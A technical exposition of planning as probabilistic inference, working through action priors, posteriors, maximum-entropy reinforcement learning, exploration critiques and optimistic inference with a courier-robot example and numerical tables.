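# Planning as probabilistic inference over one's own actions in model-based AI systems

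## What it means for an agent to predict its own actions

Planning as inference is a family of methods that use probabilities to choose actions. An agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, has a model that predicts the result of each action it could take. A conventional planner runs many candidate actions through the model and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Planning as inference instead treats the agent's future actions as unknown quantities, like tomorrow's weather. The agent assumes that it will reach its goal, then computes how probable each action is under that assumption.

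An agent that can assign probabilities to its actions can also predict them. It can learn what it tends to do from its past behaviour, and these predictions may differ from what its planner recommends.

The predictions come from a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They define a present-day world model by the distribution

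$$p_\theta(r_t, o_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the reward $r_t$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever numbers the model has learned.

Suppose a robot has ten minutes to carry blood samples between two hospital buildings, through a corridor or across a yard. The state is everything in the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and the crowd in the corridor. An observation is the data from the robot's sensors, such as a camera image of the first few metres ahead. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The horizon is how far ahead the agent plans, here 600 steps of one second. A plan is a fixed sequence of future actions ("forward, forward, left"). A policy is a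 rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, for example "in front of a crowd, wait with probability 0.9 and turn back with probability 0.1". An observation often does not determine the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door fits several locations, so the agent has to keep a probability for each location and update it as observations come in.

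### An action as an input, and an action as an unknown

In control theory and reinforcement learning, the action usually appears to the right of the bar, as in the formula above. The model predicts what will follow from a given action but doesn't assign a probability to the action itself. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) sets out this view. For each available action $a$, the decision-maker has a distribution $P_a$ over what would follow, and deciding means picking the distribution in the family $\{P_a\}$ with the smallest expected loss. In Dawid's example, a person with a headache considers taking two aspirins. The person has a probability distribution for the time until the headache goes under either choice, but no probability for the choice itself, because it is theirs to make and the decision doesn't require one.

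Reinforcement learning stays close to this picture, though its use of action probabilities can hide this. Murphy writes the probability of a trajectory (a run of states, actions and rewards) as a product over time steps, with each step contributing a factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ from the policy $\pi$. The learning algorithm is free to change the policy. Each policy determines one distribution over trajectories, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The input is now the policy rather than the single action. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that a plan fits the same formula if the policy's parameters list the actions to take.

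The other treatment gives the action a probability inside the agent's own model. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses both treatments. It describes the environment by $p(\mathbf{y}, \mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{u})$, the probability of observations and states given the actions $\mathbf{u}$. To get the agent's planning model, it multiplies in a factor $p(u_t)$ at every step, which gives a joint distribution over observations, states and actions (and over the model's uncertain parameters). This makes it possible to compute how probable each action is given that things turned out well, which the family $\{P_a\}$ leaves undefined.

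The factor $p(u_t)$ is a prior, a probability that holds before some piece of information comes in. A posterior is the same probability after the information has come in. Suppose the robot's makers gave it a default of the corridor with probability 0.8 and the yard with probability 0.2, because the yard is rough on the wheels. Suppose also that the world model predicts on-time arrival with probability 0.3 through the crowded corridor and 0.9 across the yard. Bayes' rule gives

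$$p(a \mid \text{on time}) = \frac{p(\text{on time} \mid a)\, p(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(\text{on time} \mid a')\, p(a')}.$$

The numerator is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the corridor and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the yard. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives a posterior of 0.57 for the corridor and 0.43 for the yard. The corridor is still more probable, even though the yard is three times as likely to get the samples there on time, because the posterior depends on both how well an action works and how common it was to begin with.

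The entropy of a distribution $p$, $-\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$, measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the robot's default has 0.72 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a q(a) \log_2 \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ departs from a reference $p$. It is zero when the two are equal, and 0.19 bits for the robot's posterior measured against its prior.

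### Where the idea came from

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior distributions and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal state within a specified number of steps. This approach was attractive because it let people plan using the large stock of inference techniques already developed in statistics and computer science. *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* credits Cooper (1988) with an earlier idea that the approach could build on, a yes-or-no variable that turns reward into an event the agent can assume has happened. Later authors call this an optimality variable.

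Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that Attias's version requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not be the one with the highest expected reward. They instead treated the length $T$ of the task as another unknown, with probability $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The probability of receiving the reward then equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted return, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other. They tested the method on a maze of 100 by 100 cells in which moves went astray with probability 0.2. In the states the agent had a real chance of visiting, it found the same policies as two standard algorithms.

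Control theory provided a different starting point. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, begins with the passive dynamics, meaning how a system behaves when nobody controls it, and penalises the agent for departing from them, using a KL divergence. In Todorov's smallest example, a controller can bias a fair coin, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. With natural logarithms, the total cost is then about 0.38, compared with 0.50 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for making heads impossible. Kappen, Gomez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the whole calculation of optimal control for this class of problems is an inference over trajectories. The best distribution is the passive one, reweighted by the exponential of minus the cost and normalised. They trace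 the equivalence itself to Kalman, who established it for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

In *Planning as inference* (2012), Botvinick and Toussaint applied the idea to psychology and neuroscience. They argued that much was known about habits but little about how the brain plans, and that inference could explain planning in the same terms as perception. Toussaint had drawn a similar parallel in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, where he noted that sensor processing computes a posterior over states given observations, and that action selection can likewise compute a posterior over actions. Botvinick and Toussaint conceded that most of the work was still theoretical and that the field needed predictions that would distinguish this account of the brain from its rivals.

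### Default, recommendation and forecast

The courier robot's model now holds an action prior and an action posterior. The prior is the probability of each action before any goal is taken into account. The posterior is the probability of each action on the assumption that the robot reaches its goal. Neither has to describe what the robot actually does. To predict its actual behaviour, the robot needs a self-model learned from what it has done before.

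An agent's policy can differ from its prediction of what it will do. Toussaint and Storkey derive a posterior in which each action's probability is proportional to its current probability times its value. In their experiments, however, the new policy gives all the probability to the action with the best chance of reward, because that update converges faster. A courier robot that follows the same rule takes the yard every time it can. If a faulty door forces it back into the corridor on one trip in twenty, a self-model fitted to a long record of such trips will give the yard a probability of 0.95.

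| Distribution over routes | Corridor | Yard | Implied chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prior | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Action posterior | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Self-model | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The last column weights each route's chance of success by the probability of the route. One world model thus gives three forecasts of the same trip, and only 0.87 matches the success rate that an observer timing repeated trips would record. The self-model is also much further from the default than the posterior is, at 1.94 bits compared with 0.19.

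An agent's posterior over its actions can differ from an accurate prediction of what it will do. Kappen and colleagues had a program stack eight blocks that started in two equal piles on a ring of four places. The posterior it computed gave each of four opening moves probability 0.25, which was better under the program's own cost function than committing to any one of them. But the program still had to make one particular move to build the tower. If such a program always breaks the tie in the same way, an accurate self-model gives that move probability 1.

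The distributions coincide in special cases. An agent that draws its actions at random from the action posterior eventually has a self-model equal to that posterior. If engineers fit the action prior to the agent's own logs, the prior is also a self-model. That may be one reason people confuse them. Another may be that a prior need not be a forecast. In Levine's construction, where the probability of success is the exponential of the reward, any uneven action prior can be moved into the reward without changing the result. The robot's default of 0.8 against 0.2 has the same effect as a reward bonus of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for the corridor, whether the 0.8 reflects a habit or a preference for sparing the wheels.

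Recent planners use the word "prior" for different things. Nuijten and de Vries use a uniform prior over the permitted range of actions, which adds the same constant to every plan's score and so doesn't affect which plan is chosen. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), the prior encodes which control sequences are admissible. *Rethinking Actions* (2026) trains it on the actions of experts. *PRISM* (2026) learns it from the world model's training data, as a mean and a spread for each future action, conditioned on the goal and the current situation. *SAGE* (2026) does much the same with a mixture of such distributions, one for each way of reaching a subgoal, and then uses the world model to score the candidates. A distribution conditioned on the goal is closer to an action posterior than to an action prior, but it describes the actions of whoever produced the training data.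 The deployed agent also includes a planner that changes part of this distribution's output, so a forecast of the agent's actions would have to include the planner.

### Which outcomes depend on the choice

Controllability is the degree to which outcomes depend on which action the agent takes. With actions as inputs, one can read it off by comparing the members of the family $\{P_a\}$. Dawid mentions a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is presumably the same either way, so the person has no control over the rain, but considerable control over getting wet. The courier robot's choice of route moves the chance of arriving on time from 0.3 to 0.9. (Empowerment, a measure from information theory, expresses this kind of dependence in bits.)

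The difference of 0.6 is the same in every row of the table, but the outcome looks more certain in some rows than in others. An agent that consults its self-model expects to arrive on time with probability 0.87 and concludes that it has little left to decide, but the probability is that high only because the agent keeps choosing the yard.

Including actions in the model creates other problems. An agent that assumes success may also infer that chance events will go its way, and plan as if it could choose them. Nuijten and de Vries prevent this by fixing the transition probabilities at their values in the world model and leaving only the action probabilities free, arguing that the agent can neither control the noise in its environment nor infer it by planning. Correlations in past behavior can also mislead the agent. If a robot has tended to use the corridor on wet days, a corridor trip in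 its records is evidence of rain, but manually sending the robot down the corridor (an intervention, in the language of causal inference) does not cause rain. A model that learned from those records and treats the robot's next action as one more observed event will wrongly take that action as evidence of rain.

The dispute over whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own actions therefore bears on which outcomes the agent takes to depend on its choices. It also bears on when a prediction of its own behaviour, even an accurate one, makes the agent wrong about that dependence.

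## Planning as inference: assuming success and inferring the actions

The courier robot's posterior rested on an event that its world model could already predict, arriving on time. Most tasks come with no such event, only a reward at every step, and a running total of rewards gives the agent nothing to condition on. Levine's tutorial, a standard reference for the method, fills the gap by giving every time step $t$ its own yes-or-no optimality variable, $\mathcal{O}_t$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at that step, the probability of a "yes" is

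$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s, a) = \exp(r(s, a)).$$

A reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, a reward of −1 gives it probability 0.37, and a reward of −2 gives it 0.14. Rewards can't be above zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this. The planner assumes that $\mathcal{O}_t$ equals 1 at every step, although it is never observed.

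The exponential has a convenient property here. Rewards add up over time, while probabilities multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. The probability that all $T$ steps of a trajectory $\tau$ are optimal is therefore the exponential of its total reward, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \propto \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

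The term in square brackets is the probability of the trajectory before conditioning on the goal, and it depends on the action prior and the world model. If the environment is deterministic and the prior is uniform over the same number of actions in every state, this term is the same for every possible trajectory. One more unit of reward then makes a trajectory 2.7 times as probable.

### Working backwards from the last step

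Listing all trajectories is hopeless for long tasks. A robot with two options per second has $2^{600}$ of them in ten minutes. Levine's tutorial instead uses backward messages, numbers that the algorithm computes at the last time step and passes back one step at a time. The message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from $t$ to the end is optimal if the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The message $\beta_t(s)$ is the same probability before the agent has picked an action. At the last step, $\beta_T(s,a)=\exp(r(s,a))$. At earlier steps,

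$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a))\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a).$$

The action posterior follows from the two messages:

$$p(a \mid s, \mathcal{O}_{t:T}=1) = \frac{p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s)}.$$

Earlier steps drop out because the current state already contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

In an example task with two steps, the prior is uniform over two actions at each step. Action $a$ gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the second action gives either 0 or −1. Action $b$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where either second action gives −2. The calculation starts at the second step, where the two messages after $a$ are $\exp(0)=1$ and $\exp(-1)=0.368$, which average 0.684. After $b$, both messages are $\exp(-2)=0.135$.

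| First action | Reward now | Message from the next state | Message for the action | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1 | 0.684 | 0.368 × 0.684 = 0.252 | 0.65 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.135 | 1 × 0.135 = 0.135 | 0.35 |

The agent favours $a$ although $b$ has the higher immediate reward, because the message carries the loss of 2 that follows $b$ back to the first decision. If the agent takes $a$, the same formula gives the second action with zero reward a probability of 1/1.368, or 0.73.

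### Soft values and maximum entropy

The logarithms of the messages look familiar to anyone who has seen dynamic programming, the standard method of computing values backwards from the end of a task. With $Q(s,a)=\log\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V(s)=\log\beta_t(s)$, deterministic dynamics give

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'), \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\exp Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is a soft value, which lies between the average of $Q(s,a)$ over actions and the maximum, whereas an ordinary planner would use the maximum. After action $a$ in the example, the average is −0.5, the maximum is 0 and the soft value is −0.38. When one action is far better than the others, it dominates the sum and the soft value comes close to the maximum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies this function with the social surplus in McFadden's theory of discrete choice, which economists use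 to model people whose choices look partly random.

What does an agent that follows the action posterior maximise? Levine answers by measuring the KL divergence between the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces and the trajectory posterior. In a deterministic environment the terms for the environment cancel. What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

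where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state. Bringing the divergence down is therefore the same as raising expected reward plus entropy. This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets credit for keeping its actions random as well as for reward. Exact inference brings the divergence to zero, so the two methods end at the same policy.

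The two-step task shows the exchange, with entropy in natural logarithms:

| Policy | Expected total reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$, then the free action | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Action posterior | −1.52 | 1.27 | −0.26 |
| Every action equally likely | −1.75 | 1.39 | −0.36 |

The action posterior has the best sum, but it gives up about half a unit of reward to get it.

In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible result, so assuming success changes only the probabilities of actions and doesn't distort the agent's view of what it can control. When results depend partly on chance, assuming success also makes lucky outcomes seem more likely, and exact inference no longer matches the maximum-entropy objective.

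### Reward scale and the action prior

Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in ordinary control, but it makes the policy less random in planning as inference. In the two-step task, doubling the rewards raises the posterior of $a$ from 0.65 to 0.81, multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.9999, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 0.51. Many authors make the scale explicit by writing $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary control. The designer therefore has to choose the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, interprets a small difference in return as a weak preference and a large one as a strong preference.

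The action prior pulls the posterior the other way, toward whatever the agent would do without a goal. If the prior gives $a$ only 0.2 at the first step, its posterior falls to 0.32 and $b$ becomes the more probable choice. With the same prior but rewards ten times as large, the posterior of $a$ rises back to 0.9996. But an action whose prior is zero has a posterior of zero however large its reward, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times a reward term.

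With an uneven prior $p$, the entropy bonus turns into a penalty for departing from the prior, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from this objective, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the special case with a uniform reference policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the best policy for this objective is the Bayesian posterior $\pi^* = p\,\exp(r/\alpha)/Z$, where $p$ and $\pi^*$ are distributions over whole trajectories and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

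### A learned policy as the prior

The prior can be learned instead of specified by a designer. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained a default policy alongside the agent's main policy and gave the default only part of the available information. The default could then learn only behaviour that is useful across many situations, and this made the main policy learn significantly faster on some tasks.

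In a system with a world model, the planner and the learned policy can inform each other. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) uses a learned policy to propose actions to a planner, then uses the planner's distribution over actions as the prior when updating the policy. A weight $\lambda$ on the KL penalty sets how closely the policy follows the planner. When $\lambda$ is zero, the policy is trained only for high estimated value; when $\lambda$ is very large, the policy copies the planner. Intermediate settings performed better than both extremes on difficult simulated control tasks, and in some environments the policy learned at intermediate settings but failed at the extremes.

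A learned prior alone can be a poor controller. In tests of *PRISM*, executing the prior's average action without planning succeeded in 7.0% to 75.6% of attempts, depending on the task. Planning with the prior did better on all four tasks. It also beat planning without a learned prior by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points across twelve combinations of task and computing budget. The prior narrowed the planner's search, but the planner still had to correct the prior using the predicted results of candidate actions.

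Language models are the most widely used case. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a pretrained model's distribution over texts, $\pi_0(x)$, as the prior. Developers then fine-tune the model on a reward that represents human preferences. With reward alone, the best policy would produce the single highest-scoring text every time. The usual KL penalty prevents this, and the optimum becomes $\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ after normalisation, where $\beta$ (here a temperature, not a message) sets the penalty's strength. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered this result independently of the earlier work in control theory. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood", an apt term because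 no one has observed the evidence it represents.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that the exponential is only one option. To stop a dialogue system from cursing, one can give texts with curse words a probability of zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts. This is ordinary conditioning on an event, much like conditioning on the courier robot arriving on time.

### Is the exponential the right kind of evidence?

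Levine concedes the formula may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by pointing to the posterior it produces. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, repeat the phrase as a criticism. Rawat calls the exponential a modelling assumption, chosen so that the posterior matches reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The match therefore follows from the design and isn't independent evidence that rational action is inference.

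*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which Alice and Bob each go to the first of two bars with probability 0.55, and Alice wants to meet Bob. Conditioning on a meeting raises Alice's probability of choosing the first bar to 0.60. But if her goal is to meet Bob, she should always choose the first bar, which gives a 0.55 chance of a meeting, while following the posterior gives 0.51. A planner can avoid this loss by executing the most probable action, but this is safe only when the prior over actions is even. With an uneven prior, the most probable action can be a worse one, as when the courier robot's most probable route was the less reliable corridor. Tolpin and Dobkin would instead have designers state preferences directly as probabilities. Someone who eats eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest may prefer that mix, in which case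 a model that treats the porridge as a mistake misrepresents their preferences.

The entropy bonus can also distort behaviour over time. In an example from Tolpin, one action ends the task and earns 1, while another earns nothing and returns the agent to the same state with some probability. If that probability is 0.9 and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, the maximum-entropy policy picks the useless action 78% of the time, because each return lets the agent earn the bonus again. Tolpin removes the optimality variable and gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. An agent that draws one such policy and keeps to it has a 27% chance of picking the useless action, regardless of how likely that action is to return it to the same state.

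The choice of formula also affects exploration. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studies an agent that chooses among options whose value drifts and whose payoffs are noisy. Suppose an option's true value is $x$ and its payoff adds Gaussian noise with variance $s$. The exponential of the payoff averages to $\exp(x)\exp(s/2)$, and normalising removes the factor that contains the noise. For a given uncertainty about $x$, noisy and clean options therefore look equally worth trying, even though the agent learns less from a noisy payoff. Piray instead uses a logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-r})$. Noise flattens this curve, so the incentive to explore shrinks as the noise grows.

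A more serious objection is that the action posterior doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In the two-step task, the posterior for $a$ is 0.65, but the agent knows all the rewards and can be certain that $a$ is better, so its degree of belief that $a$ is better should be 1. Confusing the two is harmless in this task, but it becomes a problem when the agent has to find out which action is better.

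*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the problem using an example with one unknown action. An agent chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. One gives a reward of 1, the unknown action either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The sensible strategy is to try the unknown action once and then keep choosing the best action, which has an average regret of 1.5. Regret is the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the best action from the start. Thompson sampling, which draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning, which applies the soft values above to learned estimates, uses only the unknown action's average reward, which is 0. With the rewards as stated, it tries that action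 about 4% of the time when there are ten actions and about 0.4% when there are a hundred, so its regret grows with the number of irrelevant alternatives.

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a small fix, K-learning, which takes the exponential before averaging over the agent's beliefs. The unknown action then gets a weight of $(e^2+e^{-2})/2 = 3.76$ instead of $e^0=1$, more than the 2.72 for the action that reliably gives a reward of 1. With ten actions, the unknown action's probability rises to 13%. Tripling the scale of the rewards raises it to 53%, whereas under soft Q-learning it falls to 0.6%. K-learning's regret on the problem is at most 2.2. *EUBRL* (2025) keeps the exponential and adds a second yes-or-no variable for uncertainty, which shifts the agent toward exploration where it knows little.

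Tarbouriech and colleagues replace the invented event with a real one. They ask how probable it is, given what the agent has seen so far, that the optimal policy would visit a particular state and take a particular action there. In their example, a corridor has an unknown reward of +1 or −1 at the far end. At every state the agent can leave with no penalty or continue for a tiny penalty. Soft Q-learning continues with probability 0.5 each time, so with 20 choices it needs about a million attempts to see the end. Computing the probability that continuing is optimal separately at each state does no better, because that probability is always 0.5. But an optimal agent would go past the first state only if the reward were +1. So if the agent assumes its earlier actions were optimal, continuing from any later state is certain to be optimal, and it reaches the end after two attempts on average.

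Computing this probability exactly is infeasible in most environments. The approximation that Tarbouriech and colleagues propose, VAPOR, chooses how often to visit each state–action pair, $\lambda(s,a)$, by maximising

$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda(s,a)}\Big),$$

summed over time steps, where $\sigma$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The bonus is large for pairs that the agent knows little about and would rarely visit, and it vanishes as the uncertainty does. VAPOR comes with a mathematical bound on regret that matches the best known for Thompson sampling under the same assumptions. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version reached the peak score of an otherwise identical agent in about half as many frames. Against an agent with a fixed entropy bonus, it needed about two-thirds as many.

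O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that methods based on the exponential can work extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. This is the case for a planner with a settled, accurate world model, and the backward messages correctly solve the problem its designer posed. An agent that is still learning its model also has to choose actions for the information they will provide, which the exponential of the expected reward does not measure.

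## When the planner mistakes luck for control

The two-step task involved no chance. A single gamble is enough to make exact inference favour the worse action.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays 0.6 on average, so the safe action is better. Subtracting 3 from every reward, to make $\exp(r)$ a probability, would divide every weight by the same number and leave the posterior unchanged, so the original rewards will do for the calculation. With an even action prior, the weights are

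$$\text{safe: } e^{1} = 2.72, \qquad \text{gamble: } 0.2\,e^{3} + 0.8\,e^{0} = 4.02 + 0.80 = 4.82.$$

Exact inference therefore gives the gamble a probability of 4.82/7.54, or 64%. It also raises the planner's estimate of the chance of winning the gamble from 20% to 4.02/4.82, or 83%. This error is called optimistic inference. The planner assumes that it will succeed, and so infers that chance events will turn out well.

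An agent that follows this posterior expects an average reward of 1.96 but receives 0.74. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss, as the prior does, would give 0.80, so the inference made the agent worse off. The calculation is still correct, since with the shifted rewards, conditioning raises the probability that the optimality variable is "yes" from 0.19 under the prior to 0.20 under the posterior. But this probability is the average of $\exp(r)$, which a single large reward can dominate even when the average of $r$ is low.

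### The price of pretended control

Levine traces the problem to an assumption hidden in the exact posterior, that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its actions, at a cost for departing from the true dynamics. An identity makes the cost visible. If $p$ is the world model's distribution over the outcomes $o$ of an action, then

$$\log \sum_o p(o)\exp(r(o)) = \max_q \Big(\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big),$$

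where $q$ is any distribution that the planner could use in place of $p$. For the gamble, the best $q$ gives winning a probability of 0.83. This raises the expected payoff from 0.60 to 2.50 at a cost of 0.93. The remainder, 1.57, beats the safe action's 1.

In longer tasks, the same substitution takes place at every step. The soft value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big],$$

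so one very good next state can outweigh many likely bad ones. Rare disasters almost disappear. Suppose a shortcut costs the courier robot nothing 99% of the time and otherwise destroys it, a loss of 100. The expected loss is 1, but the logarithm of the average exponential is −0.01. It would stay there however large the loss, because $\log(0.99)$ is a floor. Exact inference would prefer this shortcut to a safe detour that costs 0.1.

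Levine's repair, like that of Nuijten and de Vries, is to hold the transition probabilities fixed. The planner then looks for

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

that comes closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the nearest one from a restricted family. The terms for the environment cancel as they do in deterministic tasks, so the planner again maximises expected reward plus policy entropy. Its soft value now uses the ordinary average:

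$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

In the example, the safe action has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.6, so the repaired planner takes the safe action with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 60%. It takes the gamble the other 40% of the time because of the entropy bonus, not because of a false belief about the odds. If every reward is ten times as large, the repaired planner takes the safe action 98% of the time, while exact inference almost always takes the gamble. Raising the reward scale brings the planner closer to ordinary control in deterministic tasks, but here it makes optimistic inference worse.

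Planners based on active inference need a similar correction. Holding the transitions fixed does not prevent a separate error, in which an agent draws wrong conclusions about hidden causes from its own actions.

### Planning as its own type of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out in *What type of inference is planning?* that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Attias, for example, looked for the most probable trajectory, while the backward messages sum over all trajectories. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that planning matches none of these calculations when chance is involved.

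They write each calculation as a search for a distribution $q$ over states and actions that maximises

$$F_\lambda(q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(s_1) + \textstyle\sum_t \big(\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \lambda r_t\big)\big] + H(q)\Big).$$

The expectation, which favours trajectories that are both likely and well rewarded, is the same in every case, and only the entropy term $H(q)$ differs. MAP (maximum a posteriori) means the most probable setting of the unknowns. The last column gives the best value of $F_\lambda$ in the gamble example with $\lambda = 1$.

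| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All trajectories together | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ | 2.02 |
| Planning | The best policy, over all its outcomes | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | 1.57 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed plan, over all its outcomes | $H(s_1)+\sum_t \big[H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-H(a_t)\big]$ | 1.57 |
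| MAP | The single best trajectory | 0 | 1.39 |

At each step, marginal inference adds an entropy bonus for random actions, $H(a_t\mid s_t)$, to the planning inference objective. Marginal MAP instead subtracts the mutual information between state and action from that objective. This measures how much the action depends on the state, so marginal MAP in effect penalizes the agent for reacting to what happens.

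These differences put the best values in a fixed order:

$$F^{\text{MAP}} \le F^{\text{marginal MAP}} \le F^{\text{planning}} \le F^{\text{marginal}}.$$

Using a uniform prior over actions in marginal inference subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from its value at each step. This lowers the value to 1.33 in the example, and in general to no more than the value for marginal MAP. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows the first state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same result. The agent then has no surprises to react to, so a fixed plan does as well as the best policy.

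### The risk parameter

Changing the type of inference does not remove the optimism. The quantity that planning inference maximises is

$$F_\lambda^{\text{planning}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_\pi \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\exp(\lambda R)\big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. With $\lambda = 1$ the gamble is worth 1.57 and the safe action 1, so planning inference takes the gamble every time, whereas marginal inference takes it 64% of the time. Removing the entropy bonus has made the agent consistent about the wrong choice.

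Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call $\lambda$ a risk parameter. Any value above zero makes the planner seek risk, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. This happens because the objective, when written with KL divergences, includes a penalty of $1/\lambda$ for each unit of divergence between the planner's assumed dynamics and those of the world model. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is the same as in Levine's account, and as $\lambda$ falls it grows until no departure from the world model is worthwhile.

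In the example, the planner is indifferent when $0.2e^{3\lambda}+0.8 = e^{\lambda}$, which gives $\lambda = \log\frac{\sqrt{17}-1}{2}$, or about 0.45. It picks the gamble above that value and the safe action below it. Even when the choice is right, the planner's beliefs are slightly off. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it puts the chance of winning at 25% instead of 20%.

The two repairs therefore change different things, and a designer can apply either one alone. The probability of the gamble in the four combinations is:

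| | Chance inferred along with actions ($\lambda = 1$) | Chance held at the model ($\lambda \to 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| With entropy bonus | 64% | 40% |
| Without entropy bonus | 100% | 0% |

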